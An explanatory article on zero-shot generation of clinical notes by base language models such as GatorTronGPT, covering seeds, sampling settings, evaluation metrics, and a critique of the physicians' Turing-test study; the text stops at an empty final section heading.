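# Zero-shot clinical text generation without instructions, and controlling its quality with human feedback

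## Language models, clinical notes and human feedback

In zero-shot clinical text generation, a language model writes medical notes without being trained for that task or shown examples of it. In the simplest form, a researcher gives the model no instructions, only the opening words of a note (the seed), and the model continues them. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this with GatorTronGPT in *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, and two physicians often thought that other clinicians had written its paragraphs. They also mentioned that researchers were exploring reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, as a remedy for made-up content, but that this had not yet solved the problem.

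The problems that human feedback could fix depend on the note's purpose. Some generated notes describe fictional patients. Others go into a real patient's record, where a made-up detail can cause harm.

### Continuing a text and carrying out a request

A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of a text. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Clinical insights*, write the probability of a sentence as the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. In practice the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, software runs the model over real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. To generate text, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds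 it to the text and repeats.

A model with this training and no other is a base model. It continues text and won't necessarily do what a request asks, because in books and on the web many other things can follow a request. In an exam paper, for example, the text after a question is usually another question. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as a random web page might.

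A base model whose training data includes hospital records will very probably write a patient history when given the heading of one, because that is what follows such headings in the records. If the prompt is instead "Please write a history for a patient with pneumonia", the model may just as well treat it as an exercise for medical students and write a second exercise.

Developers train a language model in stages so that it can carry out requests. They first pretrain it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several outputs for the same request, a separate reward model learns from their choices to score new outputs, and developers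 adjust the language model towards outputs with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses preferred and rejected outputs but needs no separate reward model. In either method, another model or an automatic checker can make the judgements instead of people, which is called AI feedback.

The result is an instructed model, which many papers call a chat or instruct model. GPT-3 and InstructGPT are the best-known early pair of base and instructed models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. Ouyang, Wu et al. (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then took GPT-3 through the later stages to produce InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The training used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and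 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3.

The InstructGPT results most relevant to clinical notes come from tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain nothing that is absent from the input. On these tasks, the InstructGPT models made up information at a rate of 21%, against 41% for GPT-3, which is a large improvement but still a rate no hospital could accept. The comparison measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so it does not show how much of the gain came from people's preferences. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the added training used less than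 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, and can be thought of as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

### Two senses of "zero-shot"

The "shots" in "zero-shot" are worked examples in the prompt, the text that the user gives the model. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, then with one, then with none. The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout. With no examples, a condition they called zero-shot, the model still received an instruction in ordinary language. *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces their illustration, in which the line "Translate English to French:" is followed by the word "cheese" and an arrow, and the natural continuation is the French word. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with the instruction alone and 71.2% with examples added.

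Medical authors often use the term in this sense. Neveditsin and colleagues give the example of asking a model to summarize the key findings of a medical report when it hasn't been trained on clinical summaries. But Peng and colleagues also call their own procedure a typical zero-shot setting, and their model received only a seed. Unless qualified, zero-shot generation of clinical notes means this stricter kind, with neither examples nor instructions.

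The stricter sense of "zero-shot" is also used for models that don't generate prose. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, that was trained only to predict the next event in a patient's record. Its 14,704 tokens represent items such as diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions and intervals of time. It estimates risks such as readmission by sampling possible continuations of a patient's history. The team calls these predictions zero-shot because the model was not trained specifically for any of them. It cannot take written instructions, because its tokens cannot form ordinary sentences.

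A seed, the heading and first words of a real note, can replace part of an instruction. Brown and colleagues remarked that a bare request can be "unfairly hard" because it may leave the expected format unclear. A seed establishes the format and style, and often the patient's sex and complaint. It cannot specify requirements for the rest of the note, such as a ban on laboratory values that nobody measured.

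### The parts of a clinical note

Clinical notes follow conventions that vary between hospitals, but a few sections recur. The history of present illness describes how the current complaint began and developed, mostly from what the patient reports. The assessment and plan gives the clinician's judgement of what is wrong, often as a numbered list of problems, with the drugs, tests and referrals for each. A history can read well as a loose sequence of events, but a plan has to follow from the findings, so a drug that matches none of the patient's problems is a visible error.

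The hospital course is part of the discharge summary, the document written at the end of a hospital stay. According to *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), staff compile this summary from the notes of the whole admission, and it covers the course of the stay, the final diagnosis and the follow-up care. Writing the hospital course therefore means condensing many documents, some of which may contradict each other. Discharge instructions are written for the patient and cover which medicines to take, which symptoms should prompt a return, and when to come back. Patients usually have no medical training and may act on a wrong dose without noticing the error.

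### Invented notes and grounded notes

An invented note, also called synthetic clinical text, describes no real patient. Researchers want such notes mainly for training other software when privacy rules prevent them from using real records. A grounded note must agree with a source, such as the recording of a visit or the documents from a hospital stay.

The sentence "The patient has no known drug allergies" is harmless in an invented note because there is no real patient for it to misdescribe. It is a flaw only if it contradicts the rest of the note, for instance a plan that avoids penicillin because of an earlier severe reaction. In a draft note for a real visit, the same sentence is false if the patient said that penicillin once made her throat swell shut, and the next doctor to rely on it may prescribe penicillin.

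An invented note can be implausible, and a grounded note can also be untrue. In a grounded note, a hallucination is a statement that the source contradicts or does not support. For example, if nobody mentioned allergies during the visit, a statement that the patient has none is a hallucination even if it is true, because the clinician who signs the note would be vouching for something that nobody asked about.

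Invented and grounded notes also need different tests. A physician can judge whether an invented note is plausible by reading it alone, but has to check a grounded note against its source, because a false sentence attracts less suspicion when it is well written. High ratings for realism, such as those GatorTronGPT received, are therefore no evidence that a model would report a real visit correctly.

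Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that a draft note from a recorded visit is an indirect record of it, because equipment captures the sound as digital data, software converts the data into text, and further software reshapes the text into a note. If the speech recognition gets a drug name wrong, the language model can follow its source, the transcript, perfectly and still produce a false note.

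### Precision, recall, F1 and ROUGE

Before training GatorTronGPT, Peng and colleagues ran hospital notes through a program that replaces names, dates and other identifying details with placeholders. On test notes, 96.27% of the items it flagged were identifying details (its precision), and it caught 99.76% of the identifying details in the notes (its recall). At that rate, it would miss about 24 of every 10,000 identifying details.

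The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 97.98% here. When the two values differ widely, F1 stays close to the lower one, so a program that flagged every word would have perfect recall but a poor F1. The score does not show which error is more common, and for privacy a missed name is much worse than an unnecessary placeholder.

The precision of a grounded note is the share of its statements that the source supports, so hallucinations lower it. Recall is the share of the source's important facts that the note includes, so omissions lower it. A very short note can have perfect precision and still omit an important fact, such as a patient's allergy.

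Checking statements one by one takes time and medical knowledge, so many studies report ROUGE, an automatic measure of the overlap between the generated text and a reference text, usually written by a clinician. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Studies can report each as precision, recall or F1.

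ROUGE measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference, not whether the text is true. Suppose the reference is "The patient has no known drug allergies" and the model writes "The patient has known drug allergies". The generated sentence means the opposite, but all six of its words appear in the seven-word reference, so it gets a ROUGE-1 precision of 1, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.92. The abbreviation "NKDA", which clinicians use to mean exactly what the reference says, scores zero. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) still uses ROUGE to compare models that write clinical reports. On one section of the report, the model CELM averaged 0.56 on ROUGE-1 and 0.35 on ROUGE-2, but these scores do not show how many of the findings were correct.

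### Which models write notes in 2026

Clinics now use instructed models for grounded writing, mostly as ambient scribes. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account from the Cleveland Clinic, defines these as tools that record the conversation with consent and turn it into a draft note for the clinician to review, edit and sign. They have spread quickly. In June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic's record system belonged to a health system that had introduced or was introducing such a tool, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's, reports that 30% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.

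Many of these tools run on general-purpose models. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* studies Singapore General Hospital's scribe, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o without fine-tuning. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) reports on a scribe in the Canadian province of Alberta that began with GPT-4o and now mainly uses Anthropic's Claude models. The switch required only new settings. The scribe handled about 25,000 sessions in August 2026. About 70 emergency physicians who had used it answered the team's survey. Of its ten statements, they agreed least with the one about documentation quality, which had a median score of 2 out of 5.

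The choice of model is less settled for invented notes. Instructed models write them too. In *Almost Clinical* (2026), instructed versions of Llama and Mistral, two families of openly available models, each produced 12,960 invented health records. The usual complaint about this approach is that the notes are too alike. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of the field, lists stereotyped phrasing and sensitivity to the prompt's wording among the weaknesses of plain prompting.

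Base models are still useful here because their output varies more. In *EPSVec*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared film reviews written by people with reviews from the base and instructed versions of one Llama model. The instructed version began its reviews in far fewer ways than the human reviewers did. An AI judge still rated its reviews higher in quality than the human ones, which the team attributed to polish and standardization. The base version was harder to control and could drift from the required format, so the team gave it a fixed set of sample texts to follow. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports the same difference in variety on Reddit conversations, for every pair of base and instructed models tested. Neither experiment used clinical notes, but real notes are full of abbreviations, fragments and personal habits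 of style, and generated notes without these features would be a poor substitute.

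## Making a raw-text model write clinical notes

Researchers had been generating clinical notes since at least 2018, with models that were much smaller than GatorTronGPT and made mistakes that were easy to spot.

### Earlier note generators

Liu (2018), in *Learning to Write Notes in Electronic Health Records*, trained models to predict a note from the rest of a patient's record, including laboratory results, medications and past notes. The records came from MIMIC-III, a de-identified database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Liu wanted to help clinicians write real notes, for example by completing their sentences. The models could learn many of the templates clinicians reuse.

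Melamud and Shivade (2019), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models*, generated synthetic notes that they hoped researchers could share more freely than real ones. They trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on 59,396 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. A clinician who reviewed the output found the sections mostly in the right order and mostly true to their headings. From one sentence to the next, though, the text made little clinical sense. In one sample, a 53-year-old woman whose main complaint is shortness of breath has brain surgery "with stenting of right foot". Lists also repeated entries, and "he" could become "she" partway through.

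The notes in the same experiment were easy to predict, which may help explain why imitation works as well as it does on clinical text. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. The LSTM reached about 8 on discharge summaries, while similar models scored around 50 on a Wikipedia collection of the same size. Melamud and Shivade attribute this to the specialized jargon and repeated templates in the notes.

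In *Exploring Transformer Text Generation for Medical Dataset Augmentation*, Amin-Nejad, Ive and Velupillai (2020) further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They also trained a second model from scratch. Both models received a list of facts about the patient (age, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and test results) and the first ten tokens of the real summary, an early form of seed. The generated summaries had a fairly consistent narrative, but one alternated between hypertension (high blood pressure) and hypotension (low blood pressure). Another mentioned broken hips although the X-ray had shown nothing remarkable. Giving the models correct facts evidently didn't ensure that the text they generated agreed with those facts.

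*De-identification is not enough* describes how Li and colleagues compared four kinds of generator in 2021. GPT-2 scored best on BLEU, a measure of word overlap similar to ROUGE, and they used it to write 500 notes of at most 256 tokens each.

Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text*, reviewed 94 papers on synthetic clinical text and judged GPT models the most suitable generators, because they are trained on large amounts of text and users can adjust the randomness of their output. The review also found no conclusive evidence that pretraining on medical text makes a model better at generating it. GatorTronGPT does not settle that question, because its developers compared its notes with physicians' notes, not with a general model's.

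### Data and training

Peng and colleagues started with about 290 million notes that staff at the University of Florida Health hospital system wrote between 2011 and 2021. The notes came from 126 departments and covered about 2 million patients. The team removed empty notes, then exact duplicates of whole notes, and later exact duplicates of single sentences. After de-identification, 82 billion words remained, including placeholders for names and dates, which the model also learned to write.

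To these they added 195 billion words from the Pile, a public collection of varied English text. Clinical notes therefore made up only about 30% of the 277 billion words. The team trained the model from scratch, using the design of GPT-3, in two sizes:

| | 5 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layers (successive stages of computation) | 24 | 44 |
| Numbers that represent each token within a layer | 4,096 | 6,144 |
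| Attention heads (units that relate a token to earlier ones) | 32 | 48 |
| Training time on 560 Nvidia A100 processors | about 6 days | about 20 days |

GatorTronGPT's training stopped when its predictions on a held-out 3% of the data no longer improved. It had no further training before it wrote the notes, so it was a base model.

The smaller version of GatorTronGPT seems to have generated most of the synthetic notes. University of Florida Health's *GatorTron-S*, the documentation for a model trained on those notes, attributes them to SynGatorTron, which has 5 billion parameters and the same training data as GatorTronGPT. SynGatorTron is probably an earlier name for the smaller GatorTronGPT.

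### From seeds to 20 billion words

Peng and colleagues made about 8 million seeds by taking the first 15 tokens of sections in MIMIC-III notes. University of Florida Health describes the seeds slightly differently, as a section heading plus 10 to 15 words. One of its examples reads "DISCHARGE DIAGNOSES: 1. Prematurity. 2. Chronic lung disease. 3. Patent ductus". Another is the start of a medication list, with aspirin first and then 75 mg of Plavix, an anti-clotting drug. Both stop in the middle of an item, and the model has to continue from there.

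The seeds thus came from a different hospital than the model's training notes. They also came from intensive care, where patients are much sicker than in most of Florida's 126 departments, and this probably skewed the invented notes towards severe illness.

For each seed, the model added one token at a time until the text reached 512 tokens. The team generated several passages from the same seed by using different random draws. One passage per seed would give eight million passages, or about 4.1 billion tokens. A word is usually at least one token, so 20 billion words would take at least about five passages per seed.

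These passages are closer in length to sections than to whole notes. The discharge summaries that Amin-Nejad and colleagues used for training average about 2,200 words, more than four times the limit.

### Generating one token at a time

Call the tokens of the seed x₁ to xₘ, where m is 15, and the tokens that the model adds xₘ₊₁ to xₘ₊ₙ. As for any sentence, the probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, here with the seed already given:

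P(xₘ₊₁ … xₘ₊ₙ | x₁ … xₘ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), for i from m + 1 to m + n

By the end of the passage, the seed is 15 tokens out of more than 500, and the model is mostly continuing its own text. It cannot change tokens it has already written, so if it writes early on that the patient has never smoked, anything it later writes about smoking will either agree with that statement or contradict it.

The formula also shows why one seed can lead to many different notes. If every token had a probability of one half, a particular continuation of ten tokens would have a probability of about one in a thousand. With nearly 500 tokens, the probability is so small that two runs would practically never produce the same text.

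### Temperature and top-p

The user decides how the software draws from the model's probabilities. Peng and colleagues set the temperature to 1.2 and top-p to 0.9.

Temperature changes how evenly the probability is spread. A language model first gives each token a score, u, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p = exp(u ÷ t) ÷ (the sum of exp(u ÷ t) over all tokens)

Here t is the temperature. At t = 1, the result is the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature is equivalent to raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/t, then dividing by their sum so they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 shifts it toward the unlikely ones.

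Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens altogether. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and scales up their probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a note so far ends with "The patient came to the emergency department with chest", and the model considers only five next words. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

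| Next word | Model's probability | With top-p 0.9 only | With temperature 1.2 only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| discomfort | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| tightness | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| trauma | 0.05 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| congestion | 0.04 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

With top-p alone, the probabilities of the first two words add up to 0.80, which is below the threshold, and the third brings the total to 0.91. The software keeps these three words and divides their probabilities by 0.91.

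For a temperature of 1.2, the software raises each probability to the power 1/1.2, or about 0.83. This turns 0.60 into 0.653 and 0.05 into 0.082. The five results add up to 1.224, and dividing by that sum gives 0.53 for "pain" and 0.07 for "trauma". The first three words now total only 0.88, so top-p has to admit a fourth. (This assumes that the software applies the temperature first, as it usually does. In the reverse order, "trauma" would already be gone.)

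The first three words all suggest a heart or lung problem, but the fourth, "trauma", suggests an accident. The software would now pick "trauma" about once in 14 draws, and the rest of the note would then be about an injury. That would be plausible in an invented note, since people do arrive with chest injuries, but it would be a mistake if the note had already described a patient with heart disease who woke up short of breath.

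Top-p keeps fewer candidates when the model is more certain. After "Patent ductus", the next word is almost certainly "arteriosus", which completes the name of a heart defect in newborns, so one candidate may be enough to reach 0.9. For the third item in a medication list, dozens of drugs may be plausible, and top-p can keep them all. Top-k, an older method, always keeps the same number of tokens, such as 40. That would admit 39 needless candidates after "Patent ductus" and might exclude reasonable drugs from the medication list.

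### Repetition and drift

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time, can make a model repeat itself. Holtzman and colleagues tested this and other methods on a large version of GPT-2, which continued the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages ended in a loop, meaning that a phrase occurred at least three times in a row at the end, compared with 0.28% of the passages by human writers. The loops continue because each repetition of a phrase makes the model give a higher probability to the next one.

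Greedy decoding would also have made it pointless to run the model several times on each seed, because every run would have given the same passage.

Drawing from the model's full probabilities almost eliminated the loops, at 0.22%, but the text became incoherent. Its perplexity was 22.73, compared with 12.38 for the human text and 1.50 for greedy decoding, so it contained too many words to which the model gave low probability. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together are drawn too often. If each draw had a 1% chance of producing a word that doesn't belong, a passage of 500 tokens would contain at least one such word more than 99% of the time. Because the model continues from the text so far, one odd word can change the subject.

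Top-p sampling at 0.95 came close to the human text on both repetition and perplexity, with a loop rate of 0.36% and a perplexity of 13.13. It did not entirely prevent drift, and when given an opening about stranded whales, the model began to confuse the whales with birds.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later offered a theoretical reason why such cut-offs work. They proved that discarding all tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a true probability above zero, meaning it could occur at that point in human writing. The guarantee is modest for a medical note, where a wrong drug or diagnosis can easily be something a clinician might have written about another patient.

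GatorTronGPT's temperature of 1.2 makes unusual words more likely, but top-p then removes the most unusual. The combination makes sense for invented notes, because the team wanted several different passages from each seed. University of Florida Health mentions a systematic search for the best settings, but Peng and colleagues cite only their "empirical assessment", so it's hard to tell how much the higher temperature reduced coherence.

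Notes grounded in facts about a patient should be generated with less randomness. If the patient reported chest pain, for example, none of 14 drafts should say "trauma". Holtzman and colleagues distinguish open-ended writing from tasks such as summarization, where the input largely determines the output and repetition is less of a problem.

### What a seed can and cannot fix

A seed reliably fixes a note's section, style and opening facts, but it influences the rest of the note much less. Peng and colleagues print a passage that both physicians in their test took for human writing. It begins with a woman with previous breast cancer who has come to discuss surgery for a lung nodule. It moves on to her acid reflux, then to a test that shows both a small and a moderate-sized hernia of the stomach. Next, a scan for poor blood supply to the bowel shows a widened duct in the pancreas, and then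 an MRI shows nothing wrong with the pancreas. The passage then returns to the lung nodule and, unprompted, starts a new section on her past medical history. Each step follows plausibly from the last, but much of the middle has little to do with the reason for her visit.

Costa, in *Unlimited Data, Unlimited Possibilities*, Nvidia's announcement of SynGatorTron, had already warned that its notes "won't read as logical to an expert eye".

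A seed can state a diagnosis, as the prematurity example does, but it cannot make the model reach a particular diagnosis later in the note. If a researcher needs a thousand notes about patients whose chest pain turns out to be caused by a blood clot in the lung, a seed about chest pain will also produce notes about heart attacks, broken ribs and indigestion. The researcher could mention the clot in the seed, but then the note would open with the diagnosis, and the model might still write about something else later.

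A seed also cannot set the length. A second printed passage, which both physicians recognized as machine-written, is a numbered list of problems and drugs. It stops at item 14, in the middle of a brand name, because it had reached 512 tokens. The list includes bipolar disorder twice, as items 4 and 10, so sampling did not prevent every kind of repetition.

Later projects state such requirements directly, though a model may not follow them. *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?* gave an instructed model a list of the patient's conditions and procedures, asked for the social and family history, and set a maximum of 4,000 words. *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models* describes 249 invented surgical notes that GPT-4o wrote about cleft lip and palate repair. The sample prompt includes three example notes and an instruction to keep details such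 as the side of the operation consistent.

In their preprint, Peng and colleagues recommended testing whether human instructions could improve and control GatorTronGPT's writing. They suggested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and P-tuning, which trains a short string of numbers to put in front of the prompt.

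## Testing whether the invented notes make sense

The claim that GatorTronGPT's notes are realistic is based on one experiment, in which two physicians read 60 short passages and judged whether a person or the model had written each one. Peng and colleagues call this a Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether people questioning it can tell it from a person. The physicians could not tell the model's passages from real ones, but they found that the model's passages generally lacked clinical logic.

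### The physicians' test

The team picked 30 sections at random from real University of Florida notes, including histories of present illness, past medical histories, chief complaints, and assessments and plans. GatorTronGPT continued the opening of each section up to its usual limit of 512 tokens, so each machine passage began with the same words as a real one. The team then cut the real sections to the same limit, removed all formatting and shuffled the two sets together.

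An endocrinologist and a cardiologist from the same hospital, who both co-authored the paper, read all 60 passages. They marked each one as human or machine writing and scored it from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) for readability and for clinical relevance and consistency. The model's passages averaged 6.57 for readability, compared with 6.93 for the real ones, and 7.00 for clinical relevance and consistency, compared with 6.97. Neither difference was statistically significant.

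| | Machine passages called human | Real passages called human | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Physician 2 | 17 of 30 (57%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Average | 63% | 62% | 49% |

The physicians were right 49.2% of the time overall, 36.7% on machine passages and 61.7% on real ones. The gap arises because they favoured the answer "human", which they gave 75 times out of 120 (62.5%). Labelling 62.5% of the passages "human" at random would give almost the same results, on average about 37.5% correct on machine passages and 62.5% on real ones.

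### The claim that the model passed

Peng and colleagues conclude that GatorTronGPT passed the Turing test because the physicians mistook its passages for human writing more than 30% of the time. They cite a 2016 machine-learning textbook for this criterion, which goes back to Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling machine from human after five minutes of questioning. Unlike Turing's questioner, who could ask anything, the physicians could only read the passages.

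A pass mark of 30% is also too low to show that readers can't tell machine passages from real ones. If the physicians had still called 62% of the real passages human but only 31% of the machine ones, the model would have passed, even though about 65% of their answers would have been correct.

The actual result was much better than that, but the sample was small. With 120 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers runs from about 40% to 58%, and it should be wider because both physicians read the same passages. Peng and colleagues report p < 0.001 for their statement that the physicians could not tell the texts apart. Comparing 49.2% with the 50% expected from guessing would give a p-value of about 0.9, so the published value probably comes from a comparison with the 30% mark.

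The similar scores don't prove that the real and invented passages are equally good. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the real passages could plausibly be from 0.2 points less readable to almost one point more readable than the invented ones. Clinical relevance could differ by about 0.6 points in either direction. To show equal quality, the team would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference matters, then collect enough ratings to rule out a difference of that size.

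The two physicians also rarely agreed on which passages were poor. In the supplement to their preprint, Peng and colleagues sort the scores into high and low. For clinical relevance, the physicians agreed on 47 of the 60 passages, but both rated 44 of those high. Sixteen passages received a low rating from at least one physician, and only 3 received one from both. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, comes to 0.19 here. The team instead used Gwet's AC₁, which is less affected when most ratings fall into one category, and reported 0.70.

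Physicians gave one score for "clinical relevance and consistency", so a passage that stayed on a medical subject but contradicted itself could still do well. This may be how the model averaged 7.00 from physicians who thought its texts lacked clinical logic. UF Health's *Medical AI tool from UF, NVIDIA gets human thumbs-up in first study* says the program writes notes "so well that two physicians couldn't tell the difference" but doesn't mention the lack of clinical logic. It also lists notes made from recordings as a possible use, but the experiment did not test notes grounded in a source.

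### The two published passages

Both physicians took the history of the woman with the lung nodule for human writing, but several of its details are hard to reconcile. One examination shows "a small hiatal hernia as well as a moderate-sized sliding hiatal hernia". In a hiatal hernia, part of the stomach pushes up through an opening in the diaphragm. There is only one such opening, so a radiologist would normally describe one hernia of one size.

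The reasons for her scans don't match the results. No symptom explains the scan of her bowel's blood supply, and its only result concerns her pancreas. The reason given for the MRI, which shows a normal pancreas, is "suspected head pathology". If this means her own head, the MRI examined the wrong part of the body. A charitable reader would assume it means the head of the pancreas, the wide end of the gland, and the physicians may have done so. Even then, the note contains no explanation for the widened duct and no finding on whether the bowel's blood supply was adequate. The next sentence begins "Given this" and has her avoiding fatty food, but a normal pancreas is not a reason to avoid it.

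The order of events is confused too. The patient arrives to discuss surgery and brings a scan from another hospital for review that day, but the clinic has apparently seen her before and already chosen keyhole surgery to sample the nodule. In the preprint, the note's closing sentence has a date placeholder where her name should be, while the published version has a name placeholder there.

Readers notice several of these errors only when they compare sentences. Real notes, which clinicians write in a hurry and partly copy from older ones, can contain similar errors, so a physician has no strong reason to suspect that a machine wrote the note.

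Errors are easier to spot in the numbered problem list that both physicians recognized as machine-written, because each drug appears next to a diagnosis. Many of the pairs fit, such as albuterol for asthma and simvastatin for high cholesterol. But the drugs under bipolar disorder include carvedilol (used for high blood pressure or heart failure), isosorbide mononitrate (angina), clopidogrel (preventing clots) and sumatriptan (migraine). The list also puts a patch of fentanyl, a very strong opioid, under varicose veins. None of the 14 diagnoses is a heart condition that would explain the heart drugs.

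Some of these combinations would be dangerous in a real plan. Carvedilol can narrow the airways, so doctors should not give it to people with asthma, the next item on the list. Sumatriptan narrows blood vessels, and doctors avoid it in patients with the kind of heart disease that isosorbide mononitrate treats.

### Why next-token training allows this

Unlike Melamud and Shivade's LSTM, GatorTronGPT usually makes sense from one sentence to the next, but it does not keep a whole patient consistent. Part of the explanation is what training rewards. For a text of N tokens, it reduces the average loss:

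L = −(1 ÷ N) × ∑ ln P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to N

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that came next. Every token has equal weight, whether a comma or a drug name, and nearby words are enough to predict many of them. For example, "rhinitis" is a good guess after "allergic" for almost any patient.

Suppose only five tokens in a 500-token passage depend on a fact from much earlier, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. If the model used the fact to raise those probabilities to 0.9, the average loss would fall by 5 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 500, or about 0.006. Slightly better guesses at grammar and stock phrases would reduce the loss by about the same amount if they made every token in the passage 0.6% more probable. Yet those five tokens could determine whether the note describes a single patient who could exist.

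Consistency is still possible. A perfect predictor would produce contradictions no more often than real notes do, and stronger models come closer to that. GatorTronGPT's training notes also lacked some of the information needed to learn consistency. Every date was replaced with the same placeholder, so the model could not learn from the dates that an operation on 3 May comes before a check-up on 10 June. Removing duplicate sentences may also have left gaps in the notes. If the team compared sentences across notes, a stock sentence that appeared in thousands of them would have remained in only one.

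Perplexity measures the same token-by-token fit as the loss, so it is a poor test of whether a note makes sense. In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) generated several versions of each discharge note and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. Physicians still found conflicting medications in the results. In *LusoClin*, Lopes and Félix (2026) describe a collection of invented Portuguese notes that had lower perplexity than real ones under two language models. They treated this as a strength, but "medical errors" made up 7 of the 41 reasons readers gave for judging the notes synthetic.

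### Clinical logic as a standard

Peng and colleagues don't define clinical logic. A workable definition is that a note's statements could all be true of the same patient, and that its diagnoses and treatments follow from the findings. Asking people to guess who wrote a note doesn't test either condition.

The readers of the Portuguese notes, who were medical professionals and students, illustrate this. Two of them read each of 14 real notes. They agreed on only six, and called four of those six synthetic. Across all the notes with two readers, real and invented, kappa was −0.04, so agreement was no better than chance. The web application showed them an invented note nine times out of ten, and they leaned towards answering "synthetic", just as the Florida physicians had leaned towards "human".

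Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, ran a test with more physicians and a much newer model. They built invented patients from medical exam questions, fixing the diagnoses and findings before the model Kimi 2.5 wrote the connecting history. Ten physicians each read five invented and five real records in the same layout. They correctly judged whether a record was real or invented in 53 of 100 cases (confidence interval 43% to 63%), and again agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. The invented records had no assessment and plan, so the team removed that section from the real ones. The physicians therefore never saw the section where faulty reasoning is easiest to notice.

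Physicians find more problems when they are looking for them. Wu and colleagues gave two physicians 20 invented discharge notes each and asked them to identify any clinical problems. One found at least one problem in 11 notes (55%). The other, who read different notes, found irrelevant insertions, errors of reasoning, and a description of omeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, as an antibiotic. Neither physician reviewed real notes this way, so it's unclear how many of these problems are specific to machine-written notes.

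A more detailed rating form would also help. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), a study of liver cancer, raters scored 140 invented records on six questions. These included whether the entry for spread of the cancer matched the imaging report, whether the laboratory values were consistent with one another, and whether the whole record formed a single clinical story. Raters had to explain any score of 3 or below. With a form like this, the Florida physicians could have recorded the missing logic passage by passage.

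### Automatic consistency checks

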